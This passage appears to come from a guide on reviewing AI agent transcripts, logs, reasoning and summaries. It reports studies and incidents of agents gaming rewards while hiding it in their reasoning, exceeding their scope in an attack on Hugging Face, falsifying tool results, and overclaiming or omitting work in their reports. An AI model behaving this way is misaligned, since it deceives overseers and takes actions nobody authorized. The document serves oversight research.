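Someone who controls the whole file could recompute all 53 hashes from entry 40 onwards. To expose this, the recorder should regularly send the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor the people who manage the log can edit. If it sends one every ten entries, the altered log won't match the hash sent after entry 40. But someone could still delete entries 91 and 92 unnoticed, because the last hash sent covers only the first 90. The recorder should therefore also send a final hash and the total number of entries when the run ends.

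Hash-linked entries reveal changes to what the recorder wrote, but not events it never recorded. A log can pass every hash check and still lack an email that the agent sent through a script. The operator can look for such gaps by comparing records across layers, starting with any message in the provider's records that has no matching call in the tool log.

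## Deciding how much of the transcript to show

Even a complete tool log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. If the reasons appear anywhere, they are in the written reasoning that many transcripts include between tool calls. Whoever sets up a review has to choose whether to show evaluators only the final output, the output and the actions, or the reasoning as well.

### Three views of one run

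*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to reproduce a scientific paper's results by running its code. The agent edited a script to insert constants that seemed "reasonable" and then claimed success. Suppose one of these constants was a cut-off of 0.35.

| View | What the evaluator sees | Failures this view adds | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
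| Final output only | A report with a plausible number | Missing or obviously wrong results | How the agent got the number |
| Output and actions | The new line in the script, after which the script runs | Skipped steps, forbidden tools and unexpected edits | Whether 0.35 came from the paper or was a guess |
| Output, actions and written reasoning | A remark that the real value is missing and 0.35 should come close | Guesses, deliberate rule-breaking and shortcuts that look like ordinary work | Anything the agent did not write down |

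The actions show the edit but not whether it was wrong, because an agent that had found 0.35 in the paper's appendix could have added the same line. A suspicious evaluator could search the paper for the number. If the transcript included the agent's reasoning, one sentence of it might settle the question.

Reasoning can leave out important steps too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model continued with 6 and reached the right answer without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Even with all three kinds of evidence, an evaluator could not tell whether the model noticed the mistake or never relied on the calculator.

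### What AI monitors gain from the reasoning

Most evidence on the value of written reasoning comes from monitors, which are AI models that read an agent's work and flag problems. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) developed a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect facts about an agent's behaviour from the evidence it receives. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a later study of how to train for it, describes the three kinds of test:

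- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt or environment, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence that the change influenced the agent.
- Process evaluations use runs in which the model answered correctly. The monitor has to find evidence of a valid route to the answer.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor to detect something that researchers can label from the actions or output alone. One example is cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

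In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the monitor receives only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages. The main metric is the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the failures and clears 90% of the good runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging half the runs at random scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing.

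Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because an agent may receive a hint and not use it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a method from another test suite, MonitorBench. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts without a hint and 80% with it, at least half of the successes with the hint must depend on it. If the monitor attributes 35% of those successes to the hint, its score is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, with scores capped at 1. The formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would score 1. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore check which formula was used.

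Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. Giving a weaker monitor more computing time also helped, especially when it could read the reasoning. Most of the leading models they tested in 2025 were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so.

### What carries over to human readers

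People and AI monitors that see only the actions cannot detect a failure that shows only in the reasoning. When a monitor catches such a failure by reading the reasoning, it shows that the text contains evidence for an evaluator to find.

The size of the gain does not carry over to human evaluators. An AI monitor can go through 10,000 tokens of reasoning in moments, while a person reading 250 words a minute needs about half an hour. Someone with five minutes to approve a run might do better with a short list of actions than with the full reasoning. The monitors' false alarm rate also does not predict how often people will raise false alarms, since a remark that an AI model flags may look harmless to a person who knows the project.

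Reasoning can also persuade its reader. In the study by Jain and colleagues, human raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. An agent's reasoning resembles such an explanation, but it may be less persuasive because the agent writes it while working and not for a reader. None of the monitoring studies measured how reading an agent's reasoning persuades people.

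Human readers have one reason to value the agent's written reasoning more than the monitors' scores suggest. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarizes a report by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The report ranks written reasoning among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act. A manager who would struggle with a list of network connections can understand a sentence in which the agent admits that it has no permission.

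### When reasoning adds information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor could gain in principle. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property that the evaluator wants to detect, such as whether a program works only on the tests that the agent could see. They compare an ideal monitor that has the prompt and the reasoning with one that has only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, has a ceiling:

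0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0, the reasoning cannot help, and if it is 0.02 nats, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

Reasoning can say a lot about the output and nothing about the property. When the property depends only on the prompt and output, the information splits into two parts:

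*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

Information about a model's output concerns either the property being evaluated or something else, such as the names of the variables in a program. A model that has to reason in writing to solve a task must put some information about its output into the reasoning, but none of that information has to concern the property. Difficult tasks therefore do not guarantee useful reasoning.

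This calculation uses the prompt as its baseline, but most evaluators also have the output. For them, the relevant quantity is *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*, *O*), the information that the reasoning adds to the prompt and output together. This quantity is zero under the assumption that Anwar and colleagues make about the property. For example, a perfect reader of code would see from the program itself that it works only on the visible tests, and would learn nothing more about this from the reasoning.

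Real evaluators can still benefit from seeing the agent's reasoning in two ways. First, it can help when they can't fully judge the output themselves. If the agent mentions copying the expected results into the program, they don't have to find this in 2,000 lines of code. Second, the reasoning may contain information that the output doesn't. An edit that sets a cut-off of 0.35 is the same whether the agent copied the number or made it up. If half of such edits are guesses, an evaluator who sees only the edit will be right about the number's source half the time. Reasoning that always gave the source would raise this to 100%.

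Anwar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a practical monitor falls short of the ideal one. It may not be able to work out from the reasoning what the model will do, which they call the information gap. Or it may work this out but not recognize the fault, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to cause most failures of current AI monitors. People may have more trouble with the information gap when a model reasons in shorthand.

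### When training penalizes what the reasoning shows

Penalizing a model when its reasoning shows cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 7B, on difficult mathematics problems and built a flaw into the scoring so that any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer. The model also earned more reward when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. It learned to write reasoning that looked like honest work while still exploiting the flaw.

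The behaviour continued after the penalty, but the reasoning no longer showed evidence of it. An evaluator who saw the reasoning would then be worse off than one who saw only the answers, because a string of negative numbers looks odd and the reasoning would seem to explain it.

Anwar and colleagues found a partial remedy. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earns extra reward when its output is more probable given its own reasoning than it is on average given the reasoning from each of the 16. This ties the reasoning more closely to the output without anyone having to label which attempts cheated. In their tests, it reduced cheating and prevented the disguise even when training also included the monitor. But the reward covers any information about the output, so it does not guarantee that the reasoning will reveal the fault in question. They also found that reasoning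 could become less revealing even when nothing in training had penalized it.

Human ratings can apply the same pressure. If raters see the reasoning and give lower scores when it reveals misbehavior, a reward model that also receives the reasoning can learn to score runs higher when their reasoning reveals none. Raters whose scores train the model should therefore see the source material, the output and the actions, but not the reasoning. A separate group can read the reasoning, as long as their findings do not affect the reward.

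The drawback is that raters will sometimes reward a run whose fault was visible only in the reasoning. The second group's findings can still reduce such cases. In the mathematics example, the developer would use them to correct the scoring so that negative answers no longer earned an automatic reward. This would remove the incentive to cheat without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself.

### Why this channel is weakening

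Developers may lose the written reasoning even if they never penalize it. The UK AISI report that Taylor summarizes, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It describes written reasoning as the most informative signal currently available to monitors, but one under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but the inserted cut-off is not.

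UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. One is a design change that would let models reason in internal states that people cannot read. In the report, experts disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant, and about whether monitoring actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. In May, UK AISI still judged that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time.

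By December 2026, part of the decline had become measurable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI reported that leading models could solve increasingly difficult problems without showing any reasoning, and that no other method was yet a full substitute for reading it. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had published a likely cause in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Careful choices later in training may therefore slow the loss but not prevent it. Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows, although *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) still describes this control as limited.

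If a model has to write out every difficult step, reasoning that never mentions a shortcut is fair evidence that the model didn't take one. That evidence is much weaker if the model can plan the shortcut without writing it down. A team that relies on the reasoning should therefore measure, for each new model, how many known failures its evaluators catch when they see the reasoning and when they don't. If the two figures become nearly equal, the reasoning is no longer worth the time it takes to read, and the team needs better records of the model's actions and their effects.

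### What a condensed version loses

Some commercial models do not return their full reasoning, and a developer may also shorten it to save time or protect trade secrets. Shortening can make the reasoning easier to use, but it removes the details that make it good evidence.

For example, the AI evaluation organization METR examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of its work, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". A summary might accurately report that the agent considered the scope of its task and decided to proceed, but an investigator reading it could not tell that the agent knew it was exceeding its instructions, or why it went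 ahead.

A condensed version also hides how unclear the original was. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of reasoning word for word, so METR paraphrased others and marked the phrases whose meaning it was unsure of. METR left out one passage because even a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty about the meaning than METR had. An automatic summary would probably have turned that passage into a clear sentence.

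Evaluators who read a condensed version of the reasoning should be able to open the original passage behind each statement. The operator should keep the full text for investigations, because nobody can know in advance which remark will matter.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

Often there are too many transcripts for people to read. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and collected 2.5 billion tokens of text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 years of full-time work to read it.

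They used Docent, a search tool from Transluce, on 2,184 of the transcripts. For each behaviour they wanted to find, they began with a simple question and refined it into a rubric, a written rule for deciding whether a transcript matches. One rubric matched transcripts with two or more failed attempts in a row at the same action on a web page, with no change of approach. GPT-5 then applied each rubric to the transcripts.

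The search found eight runs in which the agent had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out, and others in which agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In another case, the fault was in the software around the model. One of the two agent programs that the researchers used on a customer-service benchmark gave the model examples from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on those runs, and the problem was not visible from the scores alone.

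People checked the search by reading samples of the runs it flagged and calculating its precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Benchmark | What the rubric looked for | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (research on the web) | Breaking an instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing scientific results) | Verifying the work | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench (airline customer service) | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

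These results are good, but the samples are small. Even though all 31 flags were correct, the true precision could be as low as 89%.

Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases the search missed, because they would have had to read long transcripts with no flags to guide them. A search can have high precision and still miss many cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure and the search flags 50, of which 47 are correct. Precision is 0.94, but the detection rate is only 47%. To estimate how many failures the search missed, someone has to read a random sample of the 950 unflagged transcripts. If 6 in a sample of 100 contain the failure, the search has probably missed about 57.

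UK AISI used a check that takes less work for an automated monitor that looked for cheating in its own evaluations. Staff found some examples of cheating by hand, then counted how many the monitor missed. The institute still reported its results as lower bounds. The estimate depends on which examples staff found, and a kind of cheating that neither the staff nor the monitor recognizes would not be counted.

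### What the labels measure

A label can also mislead because it does not mean what readers think it means. Adeniji and colleagues audited labels for this problem in October 2026, using the faulty calculator and rules that label transcripts automatically. One rule labeled a result as verified if the model repeated an earlier calculation.

One of the researchers reviewed 81 transcripts to which this label applied. The rule's result matched the reviewer's on 67 of them, or 83%. But the reviewer judged that only 6 of the 81 showed any real verification, so labeling every transcript "not verified" would have matched the reviewer 93% of the time.

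Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With *p*ₒ at 0.83 and *p*ₑ at 0.76, κ is only 0.29. The rule labelled 16 runs as verified, but the reviewer saw verification in only 4 of them. The rule also missed two runs where the reviewer did see verification. Many of the errors came from models that were stuck in a loop and repeated a calculation without checking anything.

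The reviewer chose the transcripts and could see the automatic labels, so the sample is unusual and probably favours agreement. Two other people then labelled a random sample of 40 transcripts without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other no better, with κ again at 0.29. Both matched the automatic label for a correct final answer on every transcript, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. People seem to have different ideas of what counts as verification.

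These were simple rules, and the result does not show that Docent's labels are equally poor. In the Docent study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed well on one AssistantBench rubric (κ = 0.82). The comparison does help explain the perfect precision on CORE-Bench. That rubric covered only whether the agent had produced the required files before it wrote its report. A narrow question is easier to answer consistently, but a reader who sees "verified" in a table of results may assume the agent checked whether its answer was right.

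A fault in the surrounding software can also be mislabeled as the model's error. When a server failed to process some of gpt-oss-20b's tool calls, the model scored 52% on a set of chemistry questions if those runs were counted as wrong answers, and 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with the passage that supports it, any correction by a person, and a record of whether the label's question applied to that run and whether something cut the run short.

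### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident tested these methods on a much larger scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and why.

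| Evidence | What it contained | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agents' main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent elsewhere, and any changes made before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| About 1,300 transcripts | Actions and full reasoning | Small missing parts in most of them, some early endings, and no exact times for individual actions |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Their impressions, and how OpenAI had assembled the data | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |

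METR could ask for more data but could not access OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, using the simpler criterion of whether the agent had contacted the message board.

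To test how complete the collection was, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator with two overlapping records can use this method without relying on assurances from whoever supplied them.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked where they could. METR puts the cost at about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

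The agents' reasoning provided evidence about whether the attack was meant to understand the scoring or to steal answers. A record of the intrusion alone would have fit both explanations. The search found that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour hoped to learn about the software that would score their work, and that this was the main motive for about 60. METR concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to understand the scoring, although the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

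METR suggests that the reasoning may have been so open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The agents may therefore never have learned to tailor it to readers. The investigators were not sure of this explanation, but it fits what Anwar and colleagues found when training did reward innocent-looking reasoning.

The searches returned false positives and also missed real cases. One search, for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct of others, returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another found 96 transcripts with falsified tool results but missed at least one that the investigators already knew about. The investigators saw only falsified results that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

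The analysis could also be too generous. One attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader.

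The agreement with OpenAI did not cover questions such as how well the safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had spread, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems.

METR's positive findings are therefore stronger than its negative ones. It could quote an agent's reasoning to show that the agent knew the attack was out of scope, but its finding that no agent had tried to alert a human relied on a search whose miss rate nobody had measured. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would normally reduce this uncertainty, but a single transcript of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. The investigators could have sampled short passages instead, at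 the risk of missing a plan spread over many passages.

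## Using summaries written by a model

Most evaluators read far less about an agent's work than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. A developer who gives a coding agent a task usually comes back to a few lines the agent wrote about its own work, and may look at nothing else.

The agent can write the summary itself, or another model can write it after reading the record. Either one can leave something out or state something false. Suppose an agent has to update 15 configuration files. It updates 14, overlooks one, and deletes an old backup folder to free up space.

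| Who wrote the summary | Omission | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | "I updated the configuration files", with no mention of the backup | "I updated all 15 files" |
| Another model | A list of the 14 updates, with no mention of the backup | "All 15 files updated", copied from the agent's self-report |

An evaluator can catch false statements by checking each sentence of the summary against the log, but to catch omissions they have to go through the log and look for entries the summary doesn't mention. Someone who checked only the summary's sentences would not learn about the deleted backup.

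### How much of the work a self-report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omission in 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls in total. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report and used a language model to split it into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

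omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log).

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. If each of the four claims matches a different action, omission is

1 − 4/59 = 55/59 ≈ 0.93.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the average report left out 90.6% of the actions.

A high omission score is partly inevitable, because readers don't want a sentence for every action. If a report on a session with 59 actions makes four claims, it can't score below 0.93, however well the agent chose them. Grouping actions doesn't improve the score either, since "I read all 12 test files" covers 12 actions but counts as a match for only one. All actions also count equally, so leaving out a routine file search affects the score as much as leaving out the deletion of a database. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions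 where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is a poor way to find the sessions that went wrong.

The researchers also measured recoverability by giving a model only the self-report and asking it to list the actions that the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list with F1, which is high only if most of the listed actions are right and the list covers most of the real ones. The mean score was 0.20. The shortness of the self-reports limits this score too. A reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims, when the log contained 59 actions, would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or about 0.13.

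They found that when an agent followed its stated plan, the order of actions in its report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). The length of the reports does not explain this finding. The measure is coarse because most reports contain so few claims, but evaluators still have good reason to check a report more carefully when the log shows that the agent departed from its plan.

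### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

Fixed rules checked claims that named a file or command, and for most other claims a language model judged whether the log supported them. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had handled by hand, without seeing its verdicts. The model accepted 67% of them as supported, while the researchers accepted only 36%, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.19. Most disagreements were over claims that the model accepted and the researchers rejected (37, compared with 7 the other way).

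In the full collection, the automated check labelled 35.3% of claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish this figure but draw no conclusion from it, because the check was so lenient towards the agents. The hand coding cannot replace it, because its 99 claims do not represent claims in general. The rules could not settle these claims, and the researchers chose them to cover each type of verdict. The omission result is safer, since a model that accepts too many matches understates omission, and the true figure may be above 0.906.

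The hand-coded cases include examples of false claims. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log were text searches of the test files. According to another report, the agent had created a pull request, which asks a project to accept a set of changes, but the agent had only looked at the results of an automated build. In both cases, the report described an outcome, but the agent had not taken the action that would have produced or confirmed it.

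### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided some of this difficulty by testing a claim that software can check more easily. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files and write a short report:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
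- a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next block of work (519 documents)

All the files for a task fit within the context window of each main model, and the researchers did not break any tools or hide any files. They planted one to four defects in each task, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails. Before the tests, they listed every line an agent would need to see to identify each defect.

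A file counts as touched if the result of a tool call includes at least one line that appears in no other file. Software works this out from the transcript. An AI judge then compares the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decides whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

The researchers tested twelve models in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the gap.

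| Files touched, and what the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, probably mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when it had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but their users knew it was incomplete. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of overclaiming.

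The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. In 100 runs, Opus 5 made 36 false claims of a complete review and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made 8 such claims but left the gap unmentioned 54 times. An evaluator who looked only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

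Agents can also split the work among subagents, which are further copies or models that each handle part of a task. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to use subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. When a review was incomplete, the report was less likely to disclose the gap, and misleading reports rose from 81% to 94% of these cases. But because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, so subagents helped users overall.

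An overclaim overstates the work done and can occur even when the result is right. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of using a model's internal activity to detect false reports, uses a different definition that requires the agent to have failed the task and reported success. Rates from studies with different definitions are not comparable.

Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims. The overclaiming rates therefore apply to long reviews of many files and may be much lower for short tasks. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

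### What one line from a file can prove

If no line unique to a file ever appeared in a tool result, the agent cannot have read the whole file. The one-line rule therefore provides good evidence against a claim that it did.

Touching every file is weak evidence of a complete reading. A text search for "password" could return a single line from each of 100 files, and all 100 would count as touched. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs covered every line, so 67.9% is a minimum for incomplete reading.

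The rule also does not show how much an agent skipped. In the planning task, an agent that touched 518 of the 519 documents would count as incomplete, just like one that touched 50. An evaluator needs the number of untouched documents, and preferably their names.

A model can read an entire proof and still not check it properly. When the researchers gave a model just one of the faulty proofs, some of its reports restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and stated that the model had checked the argument line by line. The log would have supported the claim that the model read the file, but only someone who compared the report with the proof would have noticed the change.

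### What users notice

Users complain about false reports too. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. They started with 163,487 posts and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. In 679 of these, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. Adding false accounts of the agent's environment, tools and sources brings the share to 17.3%.

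These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents misreport their work. People post about failures they noticed and found annoying, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, their answers barely correlated with how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

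The survey helps explain why such failures may go unreported. Participants tended to rate the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, and they rated false reports of actions as both severe and hard to notice. Users who had experienced misrepresentation often responded by checking the agent's work by hand, which uses up some of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

### Summaries by a second model

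A second model can save evaluators some of that checking if it reads the log and not just the self-report. It did not do the work, so it should be less likely to present the work as complete. But it can still copy a claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users unverified. A second model can also adopt the agent's point of view, as in METR's investigation.

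Anthropic has used summaries written by a second model since October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). A model first reduces each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites individual interactions and rates the potential harm, so staff know which users to review first.

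The second stage can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, one request to click a button on a website looks like ordinary testing, but thousands from the same user may be an attempt to defraud advertisers. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the instructions had not listed this harm.

Staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These are good results for that purpose, but a summary sufficient for spotting fraud can still omit the one failed step that a customer would care about. If 2% of first-stage summaries lack something important, a report based on 300 of them will have about six such gaps, and the model writing the report cannot fill them because it isn't given the originals.

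Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences. When a reviewer agreed that a report suggested misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and could have cited only the few interactions that fitted its conclusion. However, the reviewers followed this procedure only when a report looked suspicious. To find out how often the summaries conceal misuse, they would also need to read the original interactions behind reports that seemed harmless.

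### Summaries that agents write for themselves

During a long task, an agent may also write summaries for its own use. When the history nears the limit of how much text the agent can take in at once, the software prompts the agent for a summary, removes most of the history, and lets it continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested how these summaries affect permissions. In one simulated task, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but left out the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs restarted from this summary, and in none of four further runs in which neutral filler replaced the misleading sentence.

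Such false approvals were rare, appearing in about 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries by two small open models. When a summary contained one, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs, compared with 7 of 120 with the filler and none with the full history. Chu decided to combine these results only after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48. The agents never saw the original request again after compaction, which may have made the summaries more influential than they would be in commercial products.

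Larger models can produce worse summaries. Chu cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries that contained instructions for the agent to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries one of its models wrote during training and 0.27% of those another wrote.

An agent may copy a false statement from an earlier summary into its final report. Operators should keep each summary in the log together with the history it replaced, so that an investigator can find where the error began.

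### Making a summary checkable

A useful summary combines a model's text with facts that software takes from the log. Here is an example for the billing audit in OverclaimBench, with invented results.

| Part of the summary | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The agent touched 83 of 100 files and saw 1,240 of 2,253 lines (55%) | Software |
| Work not done | 17 named files not opened; no tests run | Software lists the files, and the model adds the rest |
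| Claims | "The service stores full card numbers" (log entry 31) | The model writes the claim and link, and software checks that the entry exists |
| Risky actions | Two deletions (log entries 44 and 61) | Software |

Before the run begins, the operator should decide what the agent has to cover. If the agent defines the scope afterwards, it can leave out the files it skipped and report 100% coverage.

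**Agents should be required to state what they did not do.** This replaces silence about a gap with a specific claim that someone can check. The requirement is not enough by itself. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. In the activity-log experiment, a required "limitation" field had mixed results. Software should therefore add every unopened file and every failed tool call to the agent's statement.

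**Each claim in a summary should link to the log entry that supports it.** "I edited the payment file" should link to the edit. "All tests pass" should link to a test run made after the last edit, and if there isn't one, the summary should mark the claim as unverified. "I did not change the database" has no single entry to link to, so software has to search the whole log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks a claim that a tool was not called against all recorded calls, and requires a claim about the order of two events to cite both. A successful check confirms a claim only if the claim states exactly what the system tested, so a link to a test run does not confirm that "the bug is fixed".

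**Software should calculate the coverage figure.** Models are unreliable at counting their own work and sometimes undercount it. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between personal AI agents, compared the number of tool calls that models reported with the number in their transcripts. The two differed in 30.4% of 1,902 trials, and in all of those the model reported too few. The summary should show coverage of both files and lines, because the share of files alone would make a quick text search look like a full review.

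**Evaluators can check some of the claims and some of the log.** A typical coding report has few enough claims that an evaluator can check them all, but longer reports need a random sample. If 2 of 20 claims are false, checking 5 at random finds at least one false claim 45% of the time, and checking 10 raises that to 76%.

Random checks work less well for omissions. If a summary leaves out 55 log entries and one of them is harmful, an evaluator who reads 10 of the 55 at random has only an 18% chance of finding it. It is better to have software pick out the actions that could do the most damage. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 actions, about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Evaluators could review all of these and check a random sample of the other actions.

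### Do links to the evidence help?

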